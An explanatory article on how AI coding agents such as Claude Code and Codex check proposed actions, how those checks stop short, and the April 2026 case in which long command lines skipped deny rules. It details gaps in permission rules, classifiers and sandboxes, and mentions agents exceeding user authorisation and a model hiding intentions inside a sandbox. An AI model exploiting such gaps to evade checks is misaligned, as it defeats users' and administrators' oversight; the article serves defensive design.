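# Telling users when an AI coding tool's safety check is incomplete

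## How a coding agent's actions are checked, and how a check can be incomplete

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that writes code, runs commands, edits files and uses the network for its user. It can work on the user's machine with much of the user's access, so a mistaken command can delete work or send private data to a stranger. To reduce that risk, makers add safety checks. A safety check is any analysis of a proposed action that takes place before the action runs and can block it or refer it to a person.

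Checks take time and sometimes cost money. When a second AI model does the checking, each command it covers waits for a round trip to a server, and on some accounts Anthropic counts those calls toward the customer's usage. The software also has to handle commands of any length and shape, over connections that sometimes fail. As a result, a check may be incomplete, meaning that it stops early, skips part of an action or doesn't run at all. If the command then runs anyway, the user may see exactly what they would have seen after a complete check. This raises the questions of what the tool should do when a check is incomplete and whether its maker should tell the user.

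### One command through the layers

Suppose an agent in Claude Code proposes this line:

`cd api && npm test > test.log`

The command enters a folder named `api`, runs the project's tests and saves their output in a log file. Programmers call this a compound command because `&&` joins two commands on one line.

Claude Code first splits the line into separate commands. Anthropic's documentation of permission rules lists the separators Claude Code recognises, including `&&`, and describes a further check on any file that receives saved output. The line therefore contains three actions to check: entering the folder, running the tests and writing `test.log`. Without the split, a user who approved the first command would also approve whatever followed it.

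Claude Code next checks the rules that users and administrators write. A deny rule forbids a tool, command or file, an ask rule requires a person's approval, and an allow rule waives that approval. Claude Code tries them in that order and the first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. One denied part of a command line blocks the whole line, and every part must be permitted for the line to run without a prompt. In the example, entering a subfolder of the project counts as read-only and needs no rule. `npm test` needs an allow rule to run without a prompt, and that rule does not cover the log file.

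Claude Code, not the model, enforces its permission rules, but it applies them to text. A rule that denies a command works only if Claude Code finds that command in the line, and the text `npm test` doesn't show what the tests will do. A rule that denies reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a test script that opens the file itself. Anthropic says that a rule on a shell command is not a security boundary around the program.

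If no rule determines whether an action is allowed, a person or a second model decides. In what Claude Code calls Manual mode, the user gets a permission prompt, a dialog for approving or refusing one action. It shows the command with a short description such as "Run the test suite". The user knows what they wanted, which no rule can capture, but has little more information about the tests' contents than the rules take into account, and may have stopped reading the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later gave 97%. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that review can become habit.

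Auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that judges proposed actions in place of the user. In the design that Anthropic described, a fast first pass either allows or flags each action, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged ones. The classifier treats the compound command as a single action. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions, apart from simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code withholds the results of those actions so that hostile text in a web page cannot influence the decision, and the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot argue for its plan. The classifier can therefore consider a test that the agent wrote during the session, but it cannot see one that was already in the folder.

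The last layer is the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a command can reach, regardless of the command's text. Strictly, it restricts a command as it runs rather than checking it beforehand. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write to the project folder and a temporary folder and read most of the computer, but it cannot access the network directly. If one of the tests tried to write to the user's home folder, the write would fail even though every earlier layer had allowed the command. However, the sandbox does not evaluate a command's purpose, so a command inside it can still delete the project. The sandbox is also off by default, covers only shell commands, and does not run on native Windows.

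One safety layer can substitute for another. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command that it cannot fully analyse, but according to Anthropic's security page, sandboxed commands can run without that prompt. Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI describes a sandbox mode that limits what Codex can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that can answer those requests in the user's place, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The test command stays inside the project, so that reviewer would normally have nothing to judge. When a command runs unread in Codex, this is therefore often by design, because the sandbox limits what the command can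 do.

### Ways a check can be incomplete

Some checks only cover commands up to a certain length or number of parts. Claude Code's analysis does not parse commands longer than 10,000 characters, and a harmless test command that lists hundreds of file names could exceed that length. In a case from April 2026, a limit of 50 parts per line applied in Claude Code.

Other commands are short, but the parser cannot read them. According to Anthropic, if the agent writes `npm test &&` with nothing after the `&&`, Claude Code treats the line as unparseable and does not split it, so a rule that allows npm commands no longer approves it. Claude Code can sometimes check only part of the sample command, because after a change of folder it cannot determine where a log file would end up.

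The classifier runs on a remote server, and Anthropic's error reference lists rate limits, overload, server faults, timeouts and lost connections as reasons it may give no decision. The classifier may also return an answer that Claude Code cannot read, or a separate safety filter may refuse the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Such a refusal is not evidence about whether the pending command is safe. Retrying usually fixes an unreadable answer but not this kind of refusal, because the same conversation would trigger the filter again. If a user's own script changes a command after the review, the review no longer covers what would run.

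The classifier judges an action against the record of the session, and after many hours that record can exceed what the model can take in at once. The classifier may then be unable to check even a thirty-character test command. The usual remedy is to shorten the record by compacting the conversation. But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message in which a user set a boundary, such as an instruction not to publish anything yet. The next check would then finish normally on a record that lacks the instruction. This is arguably worse than a timeout, because no error shows that the check was incomplete.

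Finally, some kinds of action never reach a given check. Most edits inside the project folder skip Claude Code's classifier, because the user can review them afterwards through version control and each classifier call adds delay. The sandbox does not confine Claude Code's own file tools or the local servers that supply it with extra tools. Software can detect a timeout and report it when it happens, but an action outside a check's scope produces no event to report, so a maker can tell users about this kind of gap only in advance.

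An incomplete check differs from one that finishes but gets the answer wrong. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the classifier let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check covered the action and finished, but the classifier mistook something the user said for consent after identifying the danger. More time would not necessarily have helped, because adding the slower second pass reduced false alarms but let through a few more dangerous actions than the first pass alone.

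A check that the user has switched off also doesn't count as incomplete, because the user chose to turn it off, whereas someone whose check timed out may believe that it ran. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode removes most prompts and safety checks, though deny rules still apply. The first interactive session in that mode opens with a warning that asks the user to accept responsibility. Codex has a comparable full-access setting.

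### Failing open, failing closed and asking

When a check cannot finish, the tool can let the action run (fail open), block it (fail closed), or prompt the user to decide. Claude Code does all three, depending on which part has failed.

| What went wrong | With a user present | In a non-interactive run |
|---|---|---|
| Command too long or unreadable (Manual mode) | Shows a prompt | Denies the command |
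| Classifier unavailable, or its answer unreadable | Blocks the action | Blocks the action |
| Session record too long for Claude Code's own classifier request | Shows a prompt | Does not run the action |
| Sandbox cannot start | Runs the command unsandboxed, by default | Runs the command unsandboxed, by default |
| A user-written check calls a server that is not connected | Reports an error and continues | Reports an error and continues |

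The checks in the last two rows fail open, although the other layers still apply. An organisation that relies on the sandbox can change the first of these with the `failIfUnavailable` setting, which makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox cannot run. The final row covers hooks, which are checks that users write and attach to the agent's actions. A filter decides when a hook runs. Anthropic's hooks reference calls this filter best-effort and tells users to enforce firm prohibitions through the permission system instead. Before applying the filter, Claude Code tries to determine which commands a line contains. If it cannot, it runs the hook regardless of the filter, so an incomplete reading leads to more checking.

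Failing closed can also cause problems. Before a fix in version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode denied every action that needed checking until the user's token was refreshed. This stopped unsafe actions, but it also stopped most others. How a tool should handle a given failure depends heavily on whether anyone is there to ask.

### When nobody is there to answer

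In a non-interactive run, the agent works with nobody present to answer prompts, for example in an automated build that tests new code every night. Developers start one in Claude Code with the `-p` option. The software can still reach a point where it would normally ask the user for permission, so its maker must decide in advance whether the action is allowed or blocked when nobody answers.

According to Anthropic's guide to unattended runs, Claude Code denies any action that would have prompted the user, unless something else approves it, such as an allow rule or a program the developer has chosen to answer prompts. If a nightly build includes `npm test` and no rule allows it, Claude Code refuses the command and continues the run. With a developer present during the day, the same command would have produced a prompt. If a tool treated the lack of an answer as approval, its "ask the user"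 step would fail open.

The person responsible also learns of the refusal later and in a different way. In one output format, denials appear as messages during the run and again in a list at the end. Someone has to read that list, or write a program to read it, to discover that the tests never ran.

Makers also change this behaviour. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post, a non-interactive run would end after the classifier had blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. A separate limit ends the run if the server returns no safety verdict for ten responses in a row. A developer whose alarm relied on repeated blocks stopping the build would now need to look for the blocks in the output.

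A user can also step away from an interactive session. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete a folder that Claude Code treats as critical, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command. After three such prompts go unanswered, it stops showing them and denies these deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

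## The Claude Code case of April 2026

*Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April by Adversa AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported that Claude Code did not apply deny rules to very long command lines. If a line had more than 50 parts, Claude Code showed a permission prompt instead, and a command that the user had forbidden could run if someone accepted. Adversa added that Anthropic had dropped the rules silently because checking them used too many tokens, the units in which AI companies bill a model's work. The finding is well supported, since Adversa could reproduce the prompt, but the claims about silence and motive are less so.

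### Why Anthropic limited the check

According to Adversa, Anthropic's engineers capped the analysis at 50 parts because analysing a complex line part by part could freeze the interface, a problem recorded in internal ticket CC-643. When a line had more than 50 parts, Claude Code skipped the whole analysis, including the search for denied commands, and asked the user whether to proceed. In Adversa's technical description the entire line went unanalysed, although CSO Online's *Claude Code is still vulnerable to an attack Anthropic has already fixed* (2026) described the gap as affecting only the parts after the fiftieth.

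Adversa gives no date for the change. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code lists a possible match on 11 March, a fix for freezes and full processor load caused by permission prompts for complex shell commands. The symptom fits, but the limit does not appear in that entry or in any other between 5 March and 18 April. Anthropic's engineers knew of the limit by the end of March. A user who relied on the release notes from those weeks would have learned of it only by running into the prompt.

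The engineers explained the limit of fifty in a code comment. They wrote that fifty was generous because "legitimate user commands don't split that wide", and that above that number a prompt was the "safe default" because Claude Code could not prove the line was safe.

Prompting the user was a reasonable choice, since Claude Code could have let long lines run instead. For a user who had only allow rules, the limit made the tool stricter, because a long line of pre-approved commands would otherwise have run without a prompt. Where an ask rule applied, the user got a prompt either way. Protection fell only where a deny rule would have matched, because the prompt replaced a refusal. An engineer thinking about when to approve a line automatically could easily see a prompt as the cautious choice and overlook that it was too permissive for lines a deny rule would have blocked.

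The loss was greater when the person who wrote the rule was not the person using the tool. An administrator who denies a command across a company intends to stop employees from deciding whether to run it. When a command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code left that decision to whichever employee saw the prompt.

The assumption about length is harder to defend. It is about commands that people write, but in Claude Code a model writes most commands, and outside text can influence the model. Adversa also argues that building large projects routinely takes 50 or more steps. If so, ordinary users would have seen the prompt during legitimate work and had reason to treat it as routine.

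### How the limit became public

On 31 March Anthropic mistakenly published a debugging file with version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, and outsiders used it to recover the program's source code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reported that the researcher Chaofan Shou found the file within hours and posted a link, and that copies of the code, about 512,000 lines, then spread too widely to be withdrawn. Adversa found the limit in that code, tested it on a running copy of Claude Code and published its findings two days after the leak. It did not state whether it had told Anthropic first. SecurityWeek quotes no reply from Anthropic, so the code comment is the company's only explanation of the limit in either account.

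The leaked code also contained a newer parser, the component that splits a command line into parts. According to Adversa, this parser checked for denied commands before it gave up on a complex line, but Anthropic had not enabled it in public builds. Adversa concludes that Anthropic's engineers had identified the correct method and failed to ship it. The code supports only the weaker conclusion that someone at Anthropic had written the checks in a safer order. That person may not have noticed the gap in the older parser, and Anthropic may have kept the newer one switched off because it wasn't ready.

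SecurityWeek reprinted a line of code that sets the result to "ask", followed by the remark "NOT 'deny'". The remark could be evidence of what the engineers intended. If an Anthropic engineer wrote it, someone had considered refusing long lines and decided against it. But if Adversa added it while explaining the code, it is not evidence of intent.

It is also uncertain how serious the flaw was. Adversa called it critical in the title but rated it "High" in the details, and described no case in which anyone had lost data. In a passage that SecurityWeek quotes, Adversa acknowledged that the model had refused some obviously malicious commands on its own during testing. It argued that the permission system was faulty regardless, and that a less obvious command might get past the model. This is a fair argument, since users write deny rules to avoid depending on the model's judgement.

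### Whether the failure was silent

Adversa wrote that Claude Code gave the developer no warning, log entry or other indication that it had bypassed the security policy. Yet the same post reproduces the prompt, in which Claude Code said the line had "too many" parts "to safety-check individually" and asked whether to proceed. Adversa called the prompt an open admission of the failure.

The prompt disclosed that the check was incomplete but did not mention deny rules, so a user who had written one could not tell whether Claude Code had applied it. The word "individually" added to the confusion, because a reader could take it to mean that Claude Code had checked the line as a whole. Clearer wording would have helped, but the prompt was also misleading for a reason outside its text.

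VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reported at the time that Anthropic's settings documentation already put deny rules first. Under that order, a prompt implies that Claude Code has already looked for a matching deny rule and found none. A user who had read the documentation would therefore have had more reason to accept the prompt than one who had not. The model gave the same impression in Adversa's testing. When Claude Code blocked a denied command on a short line, the model told the user that the rule would hold whatever other commands accompanied it. Such a remark may be the only explanation of the rules that many users ever see, even though it is not a specification.

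Anthropic's release notes from those weeks record two comparable fixes. On 17 March Anthropic fixed what it called a "silent sandbox disable". The sandbox did not run on machines that lacked some supporting software, even when users had turned it on, and the fix added a visible warning at startup. On 7 April Anthropic added a banner to its VS Code extension that tells users their permission rules are not in force when a settings file cannot be read. Users could see the 50-part prompt, unlike the sandbox failure, but it did not include the banner's warning that permission rules were not in force. Adversa's word "silently" is therefore accurate for the deny rule but not for the incomplete check.

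Even a visible prompt may not have protected users much, because they rarely refuse one, though they might respond differently to such unusual wording. A user who read carefully would still have had to look for a forbidden command in a line that the software had just reported as too long to check.

### Runs with nobody watching

Adversa wrote that in automated builds the fallback to a prompt "auto-approves", but elsewhere in the same post it wrote that the prompt either is approved automatically or blocks the whole workflow. A command forbidden by the deny rule would run if the prompt were approved, but not if the workflow were blocked.

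If a non-interactive run refuses whatever it cannot ask about, as Anthropic now documents, the forbidden command does not run. The limit fails closed, and the command is blocked as the rule intended, even though Claude Code never checked the rule. If the developer has set prompts to be approved automatically, the command runs and no person reads the message about too many parts, so "silently" is fully accurate.

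The current documentation cannot show how the early April builds behaved, but one release note suggests that prompts were not reliable in every mode. On 9 April, Anthropic fixed a fault that let compound commands skip mandatory prompts in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses most prompts. Anthropic did not connect this fault with the 50-part limit.

### Whether token cost was the motive

Adversa extends its argument about motive to AI agents in general. It reasons that every safety check in an agent uses the same token budget as the user's work. It says AI companies currently sell tokens below cost, and it expects finance teams to press engineers to cut the checks when prices rise to cover that cost. Adversa presents the 50-part limit as the first visible sign of this conflict.

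Adversa's own evidence suggests that the cap addressed slow performance rather than Anthropic's spending. The ticket it cites concerned a frozen interface, and the release note of 11 March, which may concern the same problem, also refers to processor load. Matching a deny rule means comparing the rule with the text of a command, which ordinary software can do without calling a model. Adversa makes nearly the same point when it says that deny-rule matching takes little computation and the fuller analysis takes much more, and recommends matching the rules on every line while capping only the rest. It gives no token count and identifies no model call in the analysis that Anthropic capped. If the work ran entirely on the developer's computer, as this suggests, then the developer had to wait for it, and capping it saved Anthropic little or nothing on its own bills.

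Capping the analysis was a deliberate trade-off for responsiveness, made without an identifiable announcement, but losing the deny rules looks more like an accident. Matching deny rules was fast, so Anthropic gained almost nothing by skipping it. The likeliest explanation is that this check disappeared along with the slower analysis because both came after the same cut-off. Adversa comes close to this view late in the post, where it calls the change a reasonable performance fix that failed to account for the way AI agents work, and says it was not negligence.

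None of this refutes the prediction about tokens. Calls to Claude Code's classifier cost money, and a maker under pressure might well run it less often, but the 50-part limit isn't an example of that.

### Which release repaired it

On 4 April Adversa updated its post to say that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, under the description "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". VPNCentral left out "seemingly", listed 2.1.90 as the official fix and told security teams to upgrade to it. The description seems to match the flaw, since it refers to a deny rule that weakens when a check falls back.

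However, the full entry begins "Hardened PowerShell tool permission checks". PowerShell is Microsoft's command language, and Claude Code has a separate tool for it, which Anthropic introduced on 26 March as an optional preview for Windows. The 50-part limit was in the code for Bash, a different command language. The triggers also differ, since "parse-fail" refers to a command that the software cannot read, whereas the limit applied to readable lines that had too many parts.

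The dates also cast doubt on whether 2.1.90 fixed the flaw. Anthropic released that version on 1 April, the day before Adversa published its findings. Adversa's post advised users not to rely on deny rules until Anthropic deployed a fix, and CSO Online still described the flaw as open on 3 April. The words "already fixed" in CSO Online's headline refer to the newer parser that Anthropic had not switched on. Anthropic could have repaired the Bash code in 2.1.90 without listing the change. But Adversa's update mentions no new test of that version, so Adversa appears to have relied on the wording of the note when it credited 2.1.90 with the fix.

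Several later entries are at least as close to the flaw as the one that Adversa and VPNCentral cite.

| Release | What Anthropic fixed | Difference from the 50-part limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.90, 1 April | Deny rules weakened when the PowerShell tool could not parse a command | Different command language; unreadable commands rather than long ones |
| 2.1.98, 9 April | Bash deny rules reduced to a prompt on some lines that combine a change of folder with other commands | Same language and same symptom, but a different trigger |
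| 2.1.98, 9 April | Compound Bash commands skipped mandatory prompts in two modes | Concerns missing prompts rather than missed deny rules |
| 2.1.101, 10 April | A user-written hook could turn a denial into a prompt | The hook, not the length of the line, caused the failure |

The second row is the best candidate for the repair, because it describes a denial that became a prompt on a Bash line with several parts. But no entry up to 18 April mentions a limit on the number of parts, and the repair cannot be identified from the notes of that period. Anthropic may have listed it under one of these descriptions, made it in a later release, or made it without a note. An administrator reading those notes could not have told which versions had the flaw.

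Anthropic's notes from March and April list other repairs to deny rules, including one on 17 March for hooks that could override rules set by an organisation, so the company does not avoid mentioning such faults. The case is not unique, as SecurityWeek has reported a researcher's complaint that a separate Claude Code repair received neither a CVE number nor a release note.

### What Anthropic documents now

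Under Anthropic's current permissions documentation, one denied part blocks a whole compound command, even if that part is nested inside another command or a loop. The documentation sets no maximum number of parts. If the software behaves as described, a denied part now blocks a command with sixty parts just as it blocks one with two.

Anthropic warns that deny rules are not a security boundary, but its warning concerns commands written in a form that the rule does not name. It would not have covered the April flaw, in which Claude Code could miss a denied command written exactly as the rule named it when the full command had more than 50 parts. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of Bonfy.AI, told IT Brief that the bypass illustrated why enterprises need independent controls centred on their data.

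The limit of 10,000 characters remains, and Anthropic writes that longer commands "always prompt". This appears in a list of cases in which a normally read-only command needs approval, and it doesn't make clear whether Claude Code checks for denied commands before it shows the prompt. Read literally, "always" would include a line that contains a denied command, which would repeat the April problem, but with a limit on characters instead of parts. Anthropic is more precise about a line that ends in an unfinished `&&`, stating that Claude Code does not split it "for allow-rule matching", so deny rules may still work on it as usual.

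Since 6 November, organisations that want a refusal instead of a prompt have also been able to use a setting called `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` (Anthropic, 2026). With it, Claude Code denies any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, and the agent continues working. In April, Adversa had proposed a narrower, one-line change that would refuse only lines too complex to analyse. The new setting also refuses ordinary commands that the user would have preferred to be asked about.

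## Choosing what the tool does when a check cannot finish

When a check is incomplete, a tool can refuse every action that would have led to a prompt, run the action anyway, ask the user, or finish the check however much time and computation it takes. It can also run the checks that need little computation on every action and limit only the more demanding ones. Each option makes someone wait, use more tokens, lose work or suffer harm, and often that person did not choose the option.

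### Fail-safe defaults

The standard answer in computer security since 1975 has been fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credit the principle to E. Glaser and state it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

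Their main argument is that an error in a mechanism that grants permission is soon noticed, because it tends to refuse something legitimate. An error in a mechanism that excludes things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They add that designers of a large system will fail to think some cases through, and that refusal is the safer default for those.

A coding agent has both kinds of mechanism. An allow rule grants permission, so when Claude Code cannot read a line, the rule doesn't match and the user gets a prompt. A deny rule blocks actions, so a fault in matching it weakens protection and users don't complain, as happened with the 50-part limit. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, an action should not run when its check is incomplete, because the check has not established a reason to permit it. Asking the user satisfies the principle only if the user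 has grounds for approving the action.

The argument for refusing by default is weaker when nobody is watching, because a refusal in a nightly build may go unnoticed until someone reads the output. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability also requires protection to be easy enough that people apply it routinely. A tool that refuses too much doesn't meet this requirement, because its users will look for a way to turn the protection off. The principle of fail-safe defaults is therefore a starting point, but it doesn't determine how much lost work a refusal is worth.

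### A cost comparison

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it is. Running the action unchecked then has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking the user has an expected loss of *a* + (1 − *h*)*pL*, where *a* is the value of the user's time and attention and *h* is the share of harmful actions that users refuse. Finishing the check has an expected loss of *k* + (1 − *m*)*pL*, where *k* is the value of the waiting time and tokens used and *m* is the share of harmful actions that the finished check catches. Blocking the action has an expected loss of *b*, the value of the lost work.

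In a study with paid testers, Anthropic measured *h* at 0.136 and *m* at 0.89. The values of *p* and *L* in the table are invented. The loss is $50,000 in both columns.

| Option | Cost if *p* = 1/10,000 | Cost if *p* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the action | $5.00 | $500 |
| Ask the user | $4.32 + *a* | $432 + *a* |
| Finish the check | $0.55 + *k* | $55 + *k* |
| Block the action | *b* | *b* |

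In the first column, asking is better than running only if a prompt costs the user less than 68 cents. Finishing the check is better than running if it costs less than $4.45, and better than asking if it costs less than $3.77 more than a prompt.

Real checks seem to cost far less than that. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the documentation for a coding agent built around Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a delay of about 0.3 seconds when a fast first pass allows a shell command and 3 to 5 seconds when a slower pass has to reason about it. If a developer's time is worth $100 an hour (another invented figure), five seconds cost about 14 cents and ten seconds spent answering a prompt cost 28 cents. Asking then costs $4.60, and finishing the check costs $0.69 plus tokens.

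The ranking does not depend much on the value of *m*. The 17% miss rate in Anthropic's test on real actions would put the cost of checking at $0.85 + *k*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which gives $0.49 + *k*. The value of *h* is less certain, because a command too long for the software to check is probably also hard for a person to judge. If users caught only one harmful action in twenty, asking them would cost $4.75 + *a*, barely less than running the action unchecked.

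The formula leaves out false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If the other 0.9% were all mistakes by the reviewer, a finished check also loses 0.9% of *b*, or 18 cents for a command worth $20. There is also more reason for caution than averages suggest when the person who would bear a $50,000 loss could not afford it.

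The second column is there because an attacker can choose which actions exceed a limit. Most very long commands are harmless, so a maker who samples ordinary traffic will find a low *p*. But if the tool runs whatever exceeds the limit, anyone trying to steer the agent has a reason to make the harmful action exceed it, which raises *p* for those actions. Blocking those actions removes that reason. Because *p* depends on the maker's choice, a low rate of harm measured while the tool was blocking long commands cannot justify running them.

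If the lost work is worth $20, blocking is the most expensive option in the 1 in 10,000 column and the cheapest in the 1 in 100 column, where it costs even less than a finished check.

### When each option is right

Running the action saves everyone time but leaves all the risk with the user. It is the right choice when *L* is small, either because the user can undo the action or because something else confines it. Codex can run sandboxed commands without a review because the sandbox confines them.

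When a subagent (a helper that works on part of a task) finishes, Claude Code's classifier normally reviews its work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work first, according to Anthropic. The subagent's individual actions have already gone through the usual checks, so withholding the report would discard finished work for little extra safety. The same reasoning counts against Claude Code's default of running commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start, because a user who relied on the sandbox to keep *L* small no longer has that protection.

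A developer can also let the tool start work while a check is still running. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people who build their own agents, recommends this when speed matters more than avoiding speculative work. It recommends finishing the check first when the cost or risk of starting is too high. Starting early makes sense for a draft that the tool can discard, but not for sending an email or deleting a database, which the tool can't undo.

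Asking takes the user's attention and leaves them with most of the risk. It works best when the user knows something the check cannot determine, such as whether they still need a folder, and when the action is short enough to judge. Claude Code's rule for commands longer than 10,000 characters meets neither condition very well. In *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) dates the rule to version 2.1.214, released on 18 July, and lists it as a fix that stopped such commands from running automatically. The wording suggests that some could before.

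Ten thousand characters of ordinary English is roughly 1,700 words, which takes about seven minutes to read. At $100 an hour, that costs more than $11, while the expected loss from running the command is $5.00 in the first column. A user who believes long commands are usually harmless therefore has little reason to read one properly. The rule is still better than running the command unread, particularly if an attacker may be involved, but much of its value comes from making the user stop at all. Anthropic documents the rule for Manual mode. In auto mode, most commands that no rule settles go to the classifier, so the classifier would presumably review a long command instead of the tool prompting the user.

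Prompts also do harm that *a* does not include, because people who tire of them remove protection from other actions. Trębacz and colleagues observed that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with `python`, which lets an agent run almost any code outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses most prompts. A maker who adds a prompt for each incomplete check may push more users towards such settings.

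When the tool blocks an action, the user loses some work, but often less than the action's full value. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Blocking is the natural choice when nobody is present to answer, when an attacker could have caused the check to fail, or when trying again in a minute is only a small inconvenience. OpenAI advises developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out or is unavailable. These agents work with hostile code and other people's systems, so *p* and *L* are both high.

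Claude Code has a separate blocking mode called `dontAsk`. According to Anthropic, it denies nearly every action that would otherwise prompt the user, including those covered by the user's ask rules, and it stops the agent from asking the user questions. Read-only commands and actions covered by an allow rule still run. Anthropic recommends the mode for automated builds in which the developer has decided in advance what the agent may do. Users cannot reach it by cycling through modes during a session. Google's Gemini CLI has a similar default in non-interactive mode, where it treats an instruction to ask the user as a denial, according to its *Policy engine* documentation.

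Finishing the check takes time and tokens, but it compares well with the alternatives whenever it is possible. A tool can sometimes finish an interrupted check by fixing the cause of the interruption. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now refreshes an expired login token and retries the classifier request once. If the usual classifier model is unavailable from the customer's provider, Claude Code uses another, normally the model running the session. *Run Modes*, the documentation for the AI code editor Cursor, also names a backup classifier model, but it gives no rule for a review that fails altogether.

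But a tool cannot always run a check to completion, because a check with no limit can freeze the tool on a large enough input. During an outage, *k* is the time until the service recovers, which nobody knows in advance. The tool therefore needs some limit, and its maker can reduce the harm the limit does by choosing which checks it applies to.

### Limiting only the expensive checks

The most efficient design runs lightweight checks on every action and saves the resource-intensive one for the actions that remain, as Adversa proposed for Claude Code's deny rules. Qwen Code applies deny rules first, so blocked actions never reach the classifier. Qwen Code describes the classifier as best-effort and tells users to write a deny rule for anything that must never run.

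Trębacz and colleagues used a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex to show how many model calls and approval requests this approach avoids. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judged the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would have required almost fourteen times as many model calls. In manual approval mode, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

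These proportions come from one company and depend on how it configured the sandbox. The design also relies heavily on the sandbox, because the reviewer never sees the 9,280 actions inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unnoticed.

A check that takes a lot of compute can also set the rules for many checks that take little. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code's auto mode needs the network, the agent lists the hosts the command will contact, and the classifier judges the list together with the command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then compares each connection with the approved list without calling the classifier again. A command that opens a hundred connections therefore needs only one model review, and Claude Code still checks every connection.

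### When the classifier gives no verdict

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code all block an action at first when they cannot reach their reviewer or read its answer. They differ in how long they keep blocking.

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict, or an unreadable one | Blocks; with server review, ends the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict | Blocks; reports a timeout separately from a denial | Blocks; after two failures in a row, asks about the next action |
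| Input too long | Shortens the conversation if it can; otherwise asks or blocks | Shortens the input and marks the cuts; blocks if the review fails | Treats the classifier as unavailable |
| Repeated denials | Asks the user after three in a row or 20 in total | Ends the turn after three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews | Asks about the next action after three in a row |

What Claude Code does depends largely on where the review takes place. Anthropic has been moving the review from separate classifier requests to its servers, where it is part of the session's ordinary model requests. If the server does not offer review for a session, Claude Code falls back to its own classifier requests, so the check still takes place. Anthropic says that if the server offers review but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action. It waits before some of these denials to keep the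 agent from retrying at once, and the terminal shows a countdown. Until version 2.1.280, it denied each such action immediately and never ended the turn, so an agent could keep making attempts that could not succeed.

The two arrangements also handle an over-long conversation differently. Claude Code first tries to compact the conversation. If that fails and Claude Code is using its own classifier, it shows a permission prompt to a user who is present. Under server review, Anthropic tells users that the denials will continue until the conversation is shorter. Blocking is stricter, but little work should be lost because the user can shorten the conversation with one command.

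Codex avoids most over-long inputs by shortening them before the review. According to *Add guardian approval MVP*, the March 2026 code change that introduced the reviewer, Codex cuts long entries in the session record and long descriptions of the proposed action, and marks each cut. The marker lets the reviewer treat missing text as grounds for doubt, but the reviewer may not do so. If the review fails for any reason, Codex blocks the action. A review of a shortened action is still incomplete, even if the verdict is clear.

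Codex also reports timeouts and denials to the agent differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe, but after a denial it instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Without this distinction, a brief network fault could lead the agent to abandon a sound plan.

Qwen Code stops relying on its classifier soonest. After two failures in a row, it asks the user about the next action to avoid waiting for a broken classifier. One possible cause it lists, a conversation too long for the classifier model, doesn't go away by itself. The count restarts when the user approves the prompted action, so on this description a user who continues without fixing the cause would see two blocks, then a prompt, then two more blocks. This is a sensible compromise for a short outage, but over a long session it returns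 the user to frequent prompts.

### After repeated denials

Designers also have to decide what a tool does when its classifier works but keeps blocking actions. When blocks in Claude Code reach either limit in the table, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return until the user approves one. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. Users cannot change the limits, and refusals by the separate safety filter no longer count towards them.

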